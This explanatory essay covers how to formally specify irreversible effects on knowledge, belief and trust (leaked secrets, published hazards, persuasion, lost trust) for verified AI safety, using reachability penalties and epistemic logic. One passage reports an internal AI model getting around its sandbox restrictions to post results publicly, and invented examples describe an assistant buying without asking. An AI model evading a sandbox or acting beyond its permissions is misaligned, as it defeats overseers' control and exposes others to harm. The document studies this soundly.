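# Irreversible effects on what people know, believe and trust, and how to specify them for AI systems

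## Reversibility, world models and effects on minds

An irreversible effect on a mind is a change in what someone knows, believes or trusts that nobody can undo by restoring the physical world to its earlier state. An AI system has such an effect when it forwards a confidential letter to the wrong person, posts a dangerous recipe, talks a user into something, or behaves so badly that people stop relying on it. Researchers in automated planning and AI safety have long studied which actions an agent can undo, and researchers in logic have studied how actions change what others know. Proving that an AI system is safe before it acts requires both lines of work. Such a proof relies on a description of the world, which can easily include objects and data but omit the people who read the data.

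### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "guaranteed-safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of methods that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. They argue that ordinary testing finds failures but doesn't show that none remain. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it in detail for several months.

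The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, what the system must not cause. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability of failure.

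One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a household robot. Its specification covers the chores and the condition that no harm comes to people. Its world model covers the layouts of different homes, the tasks, and the constraints on how the robot behaves. Suppose the designers never want the robot to swing a loaded arm through a space where someone is standing. The model then needs to include rooms, furniture, people's positions, and the arm's reach and speed. The verifier has to cover every motion the robot could make in every layout the model allows. It outputs either a proof that no such swing occurs or an upper bound on the probability of one.

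A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for the simplest case, in which the model has some small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is at most one in a thousand, a proof that covers a hundred steps still leaves about 90 per cent confidence that the system will behave in reality as it does in the model. A model that leaves out something entirely is a worse problem. If the robot can also talk, but the model does not represent what a visitor has heard, checking the arm cannot show that the robot has told the visitor a secret.

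Their definition does contain a safeguard against this. The world model should cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much. But it need not cover anything else, so what it includes depends on what the designers count as harm. If they count only physical injury, they can leave out everything the residents know and still satisfy the definition. They would have to include some of it if they also counted humiliation or blackmail. The robot sketch includes nothing about what anyone in the house knows, although the paper expects many world models to need some account of human behaviour.

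Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding tools to build all three parts, in a programme that runs to the end of 2027. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and that early international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The agency therefore moved £18 million from training models into tooling, and the applications now start with cybersecurity. Her appendix lists dozens of possible application areas, from operating-system kernels to wastewater plants. None is about persuasion or trust, and the one most relevant to leaked secrets is the correctness of cryptographic software.

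### Reversible actions

Harm is hard to define formally, so designers have reason to look for a condition that serves some of the same purposes and is easier to state, such as reversibility. An action is reversible if some later course of action leads back to the state before it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) describes this intuitively as having a way to undo all the effects that the action caused. In planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, a state is a list of facts or variables that the modeller chose, so "all the effects" leaves out effects on anything else.

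Reversibility is attractive because it guards against harms nobody thought to list. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, hold that practical limits make every model of a complex real setting incomplete, whether people write it by hand or a machine learns it. An agent that works from such a model will sometimes do damage that no rule mentions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid that damage without a designer having to penalise each possible disruption separately. In their standard example, an agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase it has not been told about stands in the shortest path. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state protects the vase,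 because a broken vase cannot be restored, and would protect a fish tank for the same reason.

But the rule forbids useful irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Turning the ban into a penalty allows these actions when they are valuable enough, but the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the agent can't return to the starting state after breaking the first. The rule also gives an agent a reason to interfere with events around it. In one test environment built by Krakovna and colleagues, this means taking a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. They propose comparing the agent's effects with a baseline in which the agent does nothing, and measuring how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state.

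Undoing an action also has a cost, which *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calculates for a shopping agent. Every step costs one unit, except returning an item, which costs ten. Adding an item to the cart can always be reversed in one step. Once an order has shipped, however, getting the item back into the cart requires a return, a new search and a new attempt to add it, which costs twelve units if all goes well. The item may also become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, so no finite budget covers the worst case. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval before it takes an action with no acceptable limit on the cost of recovery.

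The states in the example record only how far the purchase has got. Returning the item to the cart therefore counts as a complete reversal, even though the seller still has the buyer's address and knows what she ordered.

AI companies express the same preference in ordinary language. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks its assistants to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to favour approaches that are easy to reverse. The side effects it lists include buying tickets, deleting files, sending emails and making web requests that contain sensitive user data. OpenAI also recommends precautions such as backing up the state before an irreversible step. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo what a recipient has learned from reading an email.

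### Four effects and what it would take to undo them

An observer is any person, group or machine that can learn from what a system does. A system can affect observers in four ways that a physical repair doesn't undo: it can leak a secret, publish a hazardous method, persuade someone, or lose someone's trust. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) mention a surprise birthday party as an example of private information that a system might reveal. The details of the party below and the three cases that follow it are invented and set in the same household.

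Suppose a family's AI assistant reads the week's calendar aloud, including a surprise party, while the guest of honour is in the kitchen. The family can delete the entry, move the date or cancel the party, but she will still know they had planned it.

A week later a resident locks herself out. The assistant works out how to open that make of lock without a key, then posts the method on a neighbourhood forum to help others. Deleting the post removes one copy. Restoring the earlier position would mean removing the knowledge from every reader and everyone they have told, and there is no list of those people. The method also keeps working for as long as people have those locks on their doors, whereas the secret of the party is worthless the day after. The owners can buy new locks, which compensates for the publication but doesn't remove what anyone learned.

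It is less clear whether persuasion can be reversed. Suppose an assistant told to cut a household's bills convinces the father, over several evenings, that his plumber of twenty years overcharges, and he cancels the contract. Signing a new one takes ten minutes, but reversing the effect on his mind would mean restoring his earlier opinion, held as firmly as before. Persuading him back might achieve that, or it might leave him with the old conclusion for new reasons, all supplied by the assistant. It is not obvious whether that should count as the earlier state.

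Then the assistant buys a sofa without asking. The shop takes it back and refunds the full price, but the mother now checks every purchase herself. To reverse this effect, she would again have to expect the assistant to ask first and be willing to act on that expectation without checking. Her new opinion of the assistant is accurate, so nobody can restore the old one by pointing out a mistake. Only a run of better behaviour would give her grounds to change her mind.

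### Knowledge, belief and epistemic side effects

In the party and lock examples, people come to know something, while in the plumber and sofa examples they change what they believe, correctly or not. Klassen and colleagues distinguish knowledge from belief only by requiring that knowledge be true. They set aside other conditions that philosophers discuss, such as justification. Logicians also have a formal definition of knowledge, which starts from the situations an observer still considers possible.

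One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. I eat the chocolate cake in the fridge, and you, unaware that I have, still expect to eat it after dinner. You believe there is cake in the fridge, just as you did this morning, but that belief is no longer knowledge because it is now false. An AI system can therefore take away someone's knowledge without interacting with them, by changing the world without their noticing.

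An epistemic side effect is a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that was not part of the system's objective. The term extends the older idea of a physical side effect, such as a broken vase. Klassen and colleagues observe that the reward functions most researchers use in training depend only on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs. The researchers describe three forms of epistemic side effect.

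The most familiar effect on minds is a false belief. A system can create one by passing on misinformation, by doing something that others see and misread, or by secretly changing the world, as in the cake example.

Ignorance is a separate form of irreversibility. If I change your password, you no longer know how to get into your account. A robot that moves things to places nobody knows about has the same effect on the people who need them. The robot itself may also no longer know exactly where things are if it clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder.

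The form that people are least likely to expect is an unwelcome true belief. For example, Bob thinks that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and catches the disease. The new true belief harms him because he already had the false belief that visiting would be safe. A leaked secret also creates an unwelcome true belief, but that belief does harm without being combined with a false one.

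The forms describe what a person ends up knowing or believing, and a single action can produce more than one of them. McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk with the same title as the paper, uses the changed password as an example of ignorance and later as an example of an outdated belief. Both descriptions fit, because you wrongly believe that the old password works until you try to log in, and afterwards you know that you do not know the new one. Similarly, if you see me pick up the car keys and infer that I am going out with the car, you may be right or wrong, and the action looks the same either way.

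The four household effects do not correspond one-to-one with the three forms. The party and the lock both involve unwelcome true beliefs. Persuasion can leave someone with a true belief or a false one, and lost trust can rest on either. The mother is right about the sofa, but she might instead have seen a cleaning robot beside an open jewellery box and wrongly concluded that it steals. An explanation could repair distrust based on that kind of mistake.

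McIlraith argues that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to predict and detect. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they cannot inspect each other's beliefs. In her example, a passenger tells a driver to turn right, and the driver, assuming the passenger has checked for cyclists, turns and kills one. The argument is persuasive about detection, but how often AI systems cause harm in this way is a separate question, and the evidence from Klassen and colleagues is a handful of experiments in a simulated kitchen. They also concede that whether an effect on beliefs is bad often depends on perspective, since few people object when parents tell their children about the tooth fairy.

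Repairing a physical change sometimes reverses its epistemic side effect too. If I put an identical cake in the fridge before you open the door, your belief that there is cake for dinner is true again, and you regain your knowledge under Klassen and colleagues' definition. Resetting the password to the old one works the same way if you have not tried to log in meanwhile. Changing the world back is enough in both cases because the system left the observer's mind alone, but it is no longer enough once the observer has seen or heard something, as the guest of honour has.

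## Why a check on physical state misses a leak

Suppose a building firm's AI assistant manages the firm's public web page and posts the price the firm plans to bid for a contract. A rival reads the page before the assistant deletes the post. The page is now exactly as it was before the post, but the rival knows what price to beat. Whether a safety check detects the harm depends on which variables its world model contains.

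### A model with two states

The smallest model of this page has one variable, which is either "absent" or "online". At each step the assistant can post, delete or wait. Posting changes the page from absent to online, and deleting changes it back. A verifier that checks whether the assistant can always return to the starting state will therefore approve posting. Its proof will be correct, because deletion undoes everything within the model.

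The finer measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, the relative reachability penalty, gives the same answer. For each state s in the model, let R be the highest probability with which the agent can eventually get to s. The calculation finds R once from the baseline state, in which the agent did nothing, and once from the current state. It then averages the losses over all states, ignoring any gains:

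penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. In the two-state model, the assistant can reach both states with certainty from either one, so each difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the penalty is zero. A discounted version of R assigns lower values to states that take more steps to reach. With that version, the penalty would be small while the post is online and zero once the assistant has deleted it.

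Learning from experience which changes are irreversible doesn't help either. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trains a function of the environment's state to rise as much as possible over time. States with more broken vases get higher values, because an agent acting at random breaks vases and doesn't mend them. A rise in the function then serves as a penalty. But an agent acting at random takes the post down as often as it puts it up, so in the two-state model the function stays flat. An incomplete state can also make a reversible process look irreversible. In the paper's example, a pendulum slowing down looks irreversible because the state doesn't include the microscopic processes behind friction.

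Some recent designs for AI agents also build recovery around physical state. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of a file, configuration or database before changing it, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, which may include sending emails and publishing messages. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides the state into the agent's own accumulated information, which an operator can always cut back, and the external world, which the operator can restore only in part. Under this division, the firm could make its assistant forget the bid, but the rival's knowledge of it would have to be part of the external world, if the designer recorded it at all. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call does not remove copied data.

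### Adding a reader

We now add one variable to the model. It is 0 until a rival reads the bid and 1 from then on, because we assume rivals don't forget. The model then has four states.

| Post | Has a rival read the bid? | States the assistant can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| absent | no | all four |
| online | no | all four |
| online | yes | only the two in which a rival has read it |
| absent | yes | only the two in which a rival has read it |

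Once a rival has read the bid, the assistant can't get back to the starting state, even by deleting the post. Both the simple reversibility rule and the relative reachability penalty now catch the leak. If the assistant had done nothing, it could still reach all four states, but now it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to interpret such a number. It treats each state as a possible future task, and rewards the agent for staying able to do the tasks it could have done by default. On that reading, a score of 0.5 means the leak has ruled out half the tasks the firm might have set, including submitting a bid that no rival has read. The score does not measure how much the firm has lost, because leaking a lunch menu instead of the bid would also score 0.5.

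A rival may not look at the page straight away. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of reading the post in each step it is online. The chance that the bid is still unread after five steps is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 41 per cent. The expected penalty is then about 0.2. A verifier can also calculate how long the post may stay up. If the specification allows a 20 per cent chance of a leak, the limit is two steps, which carry a 19 per cent chance.

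The assistant usually can't observe the new variable. An empty page looks the same whether or not a rival has read the post, so the verifier has to track the probability that one has. Deleting the post stops that probability from rising but doesn't lower it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, got around its sandbox restrictions and submitted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of the later record entries that cite it came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

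The choice of baseline affects whether an agent has any reason to delete a post before someone reads it. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. In its simplest form, it misses the leak even in the four-state model. When the assistant posts the bid, the penalty is zero because nobody has read it and the assistant can still delete it. The assistant then waits, which is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty stays zero even in the step when the rival reads the page.

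The usual remedy is to project the consequences of each action forward and penalise the agent for them when it acts. If there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that someone reads the post, and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty for posting is about 0.45. But the assistant receives this penalty whether or not it later deletes the post, so it still has no reason to delete it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate the same problem with an agent that leaves a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent for opening the door but gives it no reason to close the door afterwards.

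They recommend comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, which would give the assistant a reason to delete the post early. This baseline also has a known flaw. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

### Measures based on the agent's own abilities

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what the agent can achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal, the method compares how well the agent could pursue it after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. Designers often get an objective wrong and correct it later, and an agent that has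 stayed able to pursue other goals can still pursue the corrected one.

The method works well in small grid worlds, where Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could be enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since damage that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others.

A leaked bid doesn't hinder the assistant, which can still write pages, send emails and prepare tenders as well as before once it has deleted the post. If the auxiliary goals concern work of that kind, they all remain as attainable as they were, and the whole loss falls on the firm. With goals drawn at random over the four-state model, the leak would make some goals harder to attain, because some would depend on the bid being unread. But that is only because the designer had already included the reader in the model.

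*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves the method in other respects. It identifies three limitations of the original: the method has to compute the best way of pursuing every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. The new approach adjusts the weight during operation, which lets it guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee covers leaks only if someone has listed them as undesirable outcomes and can tell when one has happened.

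Klassen and colleagues point out that methods of this kind consider only the agent's own future abilities. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative that counts the effects on others. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward that depends on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. A coefficient for each party sets how much that party's prospects matter.

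This can detect the leak, but the result depends on who counts and how. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to whoever wins it, the firm wins if its bid stays unread, and the rival wins otherwise. If only the firm counts, with a coefficient of 1, the assistant's penalty for the leak is 10. If the rival counts equally, its gain cancels the firm's loss and the penalty is zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula that ignores gains, which would restore the penalty for the firm's loss. Another of their formulas counts only the worst-off party and would show no change, because one party gets nothing either way.

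All of these formulas take the value of a state as input. None of them works in the two-state model, because an empty page in that model is the same state, with the same value, before and after the leak.

### When every observation counts

Klassen and colleagues observe that if everyone can see everything, every physical side effect is trivially an epistemic one too. When a robot breaks a vase, for example, everyone also learns that it is broken. This is a possible problem with recording everything that anyone sees, which might otherwise seem safer.

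The same applies to harmless acts. If the assistant posts the firm's opening hours, a customer who reads them can't unread them. If the model contains a permanent variable for each such observation, every observed act makes the starting state unreachable. The rule that protected the bid then also forbids posting the opening hours, answering an email, or correcting a spelling mistake while someone is looking at the page. The assistant could comply only by doing nothing that anyone can see, which would make it useless and very hard to supervise.

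Replacing the ban with a relative reachability penalty permits some of these acts, but an assistant that has revealed enough harmless facts can then leak the bid with almost no added penalty. Suppose the model consists of twenty permanent variables, one for each fact in the firm's files, and the assistant can reveal the facts in any combination. Each fact that someone learns halves the number of states the assistant can still reach, whatever the fact is. The first fact adds a penalty of 0.5, the second brings the total to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. After ten harmless facts the total is about 0.999, so leaking the bid as the eleventh adds less than 0.0005.

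Comparing the outcome with the starting state gave an agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Here it would make the problem worse, because people learn things all day without the assistant's help. If the model records every observation, the assistant would have a reason to stop people from reading the news. Comparing the outcome with doing nothing removes that reason, but it still counts everything people learn from the assistant as a change.

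### Naming the facts and the observers

These failures all occur because a reachability rule protects every variable in the model and nothing else, so the modeller's choice of variables takes the place of a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues advise including too much in the model rather than too little. Under a reachability rule, following that advice leads towards forbidding everything. The advice works if a separate specification picks out the changes that matter.

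For the web page, the specification might require a probability below 1 per cent that anyone outside the firm learns the bid from the assistant before the tender closes. This requirement specifies a fact, a set of observers and a period. The model can still include the employee who reads a draft of the bid and the customer who reads the opening hours, and neither violates the requirement.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what to protect, which reversibility seemed to make unnecessary. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues relate the problem of side effects to the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty in AI of specifying everything an action does not change. Listing every fact that should stay private, and from whom, is the same kind of task. In earlier work on relative reachability, they suggested weighting some states more than others and learning the weights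 from human feedback. That could shorten the list, but the people giving the feedback would still have to decide what matters.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that such value judgements are unavoidable. For example, one chemical reaction may produce mostly toxic waste and another only harmless waste, and the size of the effect alone doesn't show which is worse. The paper describes how to specify the value of side effects as an open problem.

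How reversible an action appears can also depend on which observers are counted. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools used by AI agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They class the intentional delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even if the agent can delete the message, because exact restoration requires, among other things, that no outsider has seen the change. But when a tool changes something and sends a notification only as a by-product, they consider only whether the agent can reverse the change.

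One of the two authors then reviewed a sample of the tools. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original class and 67 were more severe. The reviewer classed 65 tools as irreversible, compared with at most 34 in the original classification. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about outside observers, and partly to assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and which failures to include. Because the reviewer approved most ratings in batches after seeing an AI system's suggestions, the figures don't show how often independent reviewers would disagree.

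The firm that sets up an assistant will probably write the specification too. It knows its own secrets best, but a post can also expose someone else's. Suppose the assistant's post includes the discount a supplier gave the firm. The firm listed its bid as confidential but did not think about the discount. The supplier's other customers read the post and demand the same terms. The supplier bears the loss but had no say in what the specification covered.

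Omissions are harder to notice than unnecessary restrictions. If a specification protects a fact that doesn't matter, the assistant refuses a harmless request and somebody complains, but if it omits a fact that matters, the verifier still produces a valid proof and the assistant goes ahead. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the physical example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Its driving is optimal under a model that ignores splashing. Its engineers can correct the model after the first complaint, and the pedestrians will dry off. The firm can also add the supplier's discount to its specification after the first leak, but that will protect only future discounts.

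## Representing what an observer knows

The four-state model of the web page detected the leaked bid because its designer included a variable for whether a rival had read the bid and assumed that this variable never returns to 0. With a formal definition of knowledge, the designer needs neither the variable nor the assumption. A verifier can use the definition to work out what an observer knows from what the observer has seen, and which facts the observer can stop knowing.

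### Knowledge as truth in every possible situation

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, start from possible worlds, the ways things might be given someone's information. A person knows a fact if it is true in every world she considers possible. Someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day, with no news from London, considers possible both worlds where London is sunny and worlds where it is raining there. San Francisco is sunny in all of them, so she knows it is sunny there, but she doesn't know the weather in London. If a reliable source tells her that London is sunny, she can rule out the rainy worlds, and so she knows more.

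In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi use runs to represent knowledge over time. A run is one complete history of a system, step by step. At each step, every observer has a local state containing all the information she has at that time. Two moments are indistinguishable to an observer if her local state is the same in both, even if they belong to different runs. She knows a fact at a given moment if and only if the fact is true at every moment she can't distinguish from that one.

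Suppose a firm's server has a key, which is either A or B. On Tuesday the firm's AI assistant either posts the key on a public page or leaves the page blank. By Wednesday the assistant has deleted anything it posted, so the page is blank either way. An outsider looks at the page every day. There are four possible runs, one for each combination of key and Tuesday action.

| Run | Key | Page on Monday | Page on Tuesday | Page on Wednesday |
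|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | blank | A | blank |
| 2 | B | blank | B | blank |
| 3 | A | blank | blank | blank |
| 4 | B | blank | blank | blank |

On Monday the outsider sees a blank page whichever run she is in, so she doesn't know the key. On Tuesday in run 1 she sees the letter A, which she would see in no other run, so she now knows the key. On Tuesday in run 3 she sees a blank page, as she would in run 4, so she still doesn't know the key, although she knows that the assistant hasn't posted it.

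What she knows on Wednesday depends on what the designer puts in her local state. If it contains only the page as it looks that day, all four runs look the same to her, and deleting the post has undone the leak. If it also contains what she saw on Tuesday, she can still tell run 1 from the others. Runs 1 and 3 are physically identical on Wednesday, with key A and a blank page. Fagin and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two states agree on every basic fact but an agent knows one of those facts in only one of them. They warn against treating the two states as one, as a model that includes only physical state does.

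The designer also has to include runs that will never happen. If she leaves out runs 2 and 4 because she knows the key is A, then the key is A in every remaining run. By the definition, the outsider then already knows the key on Monday, so no later post can count as a disclosure.

Fagin and colleagues show that a model may need to include situations that an observer has ruled out. In their example, two players each hold one of three cards, A, B and C, and the third card lies face down. Player 1 holds A, so she can rule out the deal in which she holds B and player 2 holds C. But player 2 might hold C, and would then consider that deal possible. A model that left it out would be wrong about what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge.

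### Why knowledge of a stable fact is never lost

A stable fact is a statement that stays true once it becomes true, such as "the key was A on Monday". An observer who knows a stable fact will know it forever if two assumptions hold. The first is a shared clock, which means that observers always know the time. The second is perfect recall, which means that an observer never forgets anything she has observed, so her local state includes a record of all her earlier local states.

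Halpern and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, if two runs look the same to an observer now, they also looked the same to her one step ago. Her record has one entry per step, so if her records in two runs match, they still match when the last entry is removed from both.

Suppose the observer knows a stable fact at step n of run r. The following argument proves that she still knows it at step n + 1.

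1. Take any run r′ that looks the same to her as r at step n + 1. Because she knows the time, she only has to compare the two runs at that step.
2. By perfect recall, r′ also looked the same to her as r at step n.
3. She knew the fact at step n, so it was true at step n in every run that looked the same to her, including r′.
4. The fact is stable, so it is still true in r′ at step n + 1.
5. Since r′ could be any run that looks the same at step n + 1, the fact is true in all of them, and therefore she knows it.

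By the same argument, the outsider still knows at step n + 2, and at every later step, that the key was A on Monday. This holds whatever the assistant does in the meantime, including deleting the post, wiping the server or restoring every file from a backup.

The clock makes the proof simpler, but the result holds without it. Halpern and colleagues show that, with perfect recall alone, anyone who knows that something will always be true will always know it. The clock matters for facts about a particular time. Suppose a man in a windowless room knows at noon that the firm will change the key at one o'clock. He will know at one o'clock that the key has just changed if he has a clock, but otherwise he may not know that it is one o'clock yet.

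### Facts that expire

The outsider in run 1 also learns on Tuesday that the current key is A. That fact isn't stable, because the firm can install a new key on Thursday. If it does, "the current key is A" becomes false, and nobody can know something false. She still remembers A, but it no longer opens the server. She also still knows that A was the key on Monday, which may matter if there is a copy of the old files that A can open.

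A disclosure is recoverable if the observer could later stop knowing the named fact. In terms of runs, she knows the fact at step n of run r, and the model contains a run that is identical to r up to step n but in which she doesn't know the fact at some later step. If she has perfect recall, the proof rules this out for every stable fact.

The definition has to name a fact because the same post can be recoverable for one fact and not for another. The building firm whose bid leaked can submit a different price, so that the rival no longer knows the price it has to beat. But the rival will always know what the firm originally planned to charge, and can use that to guess the new price.

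There is also a way to satisfy the definition without protecting anything. We can add a fifth run to the table, which is like run 1 except that the firm secretly replaces the key on Thursday. The outsider can't see the replacement, so on Thursday runs 1 and 5 look the same to her. The current key isn't A in run 5, and by the definition this possibility alone means that she doesn't know in run 1 that the key is A. But nobody has changed the key in run 1, so she can still get into the server by trying the key she saw. A specification should therefore require that the fact has become false, or limit the probability that the observer assigns to it. The second option requires a model of belief.

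### Public announcements and common knowledge

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how events change what people know and believe. In its simplest form, everyone who hears a public announcement rules out the situations in which the announcement would have been false. When the outsider sees the letter A on the page, she rules out runs 2, 3 and 4. Deleting the post gives her no reason to consider those runs possible again.

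Some true statements become false when someone announces them. Suppose the assistant tells the outsider, "You don't know it, but the key is A." This is true until she hears it, but then she knows the key, so the first half is false. The proof of persistence doesn't apply to the statement as a whole, because a statement about what she doesn't know isn't stable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle in which children learn from each other's answers. Two of several children, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they have mud on their own forehead. The first time, they all say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud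 on anyone else and would have said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes the second time. Their first answers were true, but hearing them gave Alice and Bob the proof they had lacked.

All the children could already see that somebody was muddy, yet Halpern and Moses prove that without the father's announcement they would have gone on answering no for ever. Before he spoke, Alice knew that somebody was muddy, but she didn't know that Bob knew it, because for all she knew she was clean. Afterwards it was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on without end. Telling each child privately would not have helped them.

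An AI system can have an epistemic side effect by announcing something that everyone already knows. Suppose every employee at a firm has heard in confidence that the director resigned, and the firm's AI assistant mentions it at a staff meeting. Nobody learns anything new about the director, so a check on who knows of the resignation finds no change. But the employees now know that their colleagues know too, and they can discuss it openly or plan to leave together.

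Removing the announcement from the minutes doesn't undo this. The resignation on Monday is a stable fact, so if Ann has perfect recall, she will always know about it. "Ann knows about the resignation" is then a stable fact too. If Bob knows that Ann knows, then by the same reasoning he always will, and so on for every further level. Common knowledge of a stable fact is therefore as permanent as one person's knowledge of it.

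A post on a web page usually creates something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that communication can't produce common knowledge if messages may fail to arrive. In their example, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture. When general B receives A's proposed time, A doesn't know that it has arrived. B can send an acknowledgement, but then B doesn't know whether that has arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so no number of messages is enough. A specification that forbids only common knowledge of a secret would let an assistant email the secret to everyone, since any of the emails might not arrive.

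Requiring that no single outsider knows the secret may also not be enough. Suppose the assistant sends half of a password to one outsider and half to another. Neither knows the password, but they could work it out together. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge, and show that it is the same as what a single observer would know if they saw everything the group's members see. A verifier can therefore treat outsiders who might share information as one observer.

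### Observers who forget or miss inferences

People do forget, and they also fail to draw conclusions from what they remember. Under the definition used so far, an observer knows everything that follows from her information. Fagin and colleagues accept that this describes a perfect reasoner. Suppose the assistant publishes the product of two large prime numbers. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so they are the same in every situation that fits what a reader has seen. By the definition, every reader therefore knows them. In practice, finding the factors may take too long for anyone to finish, and a widely used encryption method relies on this. A verifier that applied the definition strictly would not let the assistant publish the numbers others need to send it encrypted messages.

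Halpern and Moses say that no single definition of knowledge is correct for every purpose. In one alternative they mention, a computer knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in its database. That definition would allow the assistant to publish the product, but it would also allow the assistant to announce the firm's bid plus one pound and say that it has added a pound.

For secrets, it is cautious to assume that observers remember everything and miss nothing, because the verifier then overestimates what they know. When a specification requires someone to know something, the same overestimate can hide a violation, so the specification needs observers who can forget. Suppose a nurse has to know that the alarm on a patient's monitor is switched off. If the AI system told her once, at the start of a long shift, and the alarm has stayed off since, a verifier that assumes perfect recall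 will conclude hours later that she still knows, even if she has forgotten.

A leak might be undone if the people who learned the secret forgot it. Logicians represent lost knowledge in several ways, only some of which describe something that an AI system could do to a person.

*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) represents forgetting by adding possibilities. If the outsider knows that the key is A, the operation adds copies of the situations she considers possible, changed so that the key isn't A. She can't tell these copies from the originals, so she no longer knows the key, though the key itself hasn't changed. If she knows a compound statement, such as that the bid is £2 million and a supplier gave a discount, forgetting either half is enough for her to stop knowing the whole, so the researchers consider every minimal way of forgetting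 it. The operation changes only the model, to describe what the outsider would know if she had forgotten, and an assistant that wants her to forget has no corresponding action to take.

*Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2025) models forgetting as losing skills. A skill can be an ability, a position or a privilege, such as access to the records of the Kennedy assassination. Two situations look the same to an agent if she can't use any of her skills to tell them apart. When she loses a skill, more situations look the same to her, so she knows less.

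An AI system can take away a skill of this kind, for example by closing someone's account. But in this logic, what an agent knows depends only on the skills she has now, so a historian who lost access to the records would immediately stop knowing what she had read in them. The logic suits a program that stores nothing and looks everything up each time better than it suits a historian. Liang and Wáng call a fact forgettable if losing some set of skills would end the agent's knowledge of it. Since an agent with no skills can't tell any two situations apart, every fact that is false somewhere in the model is forgettable, including a leaked key. Calling a secret forgettable in this sense therefore doesn't show that anyone can make it secret again.

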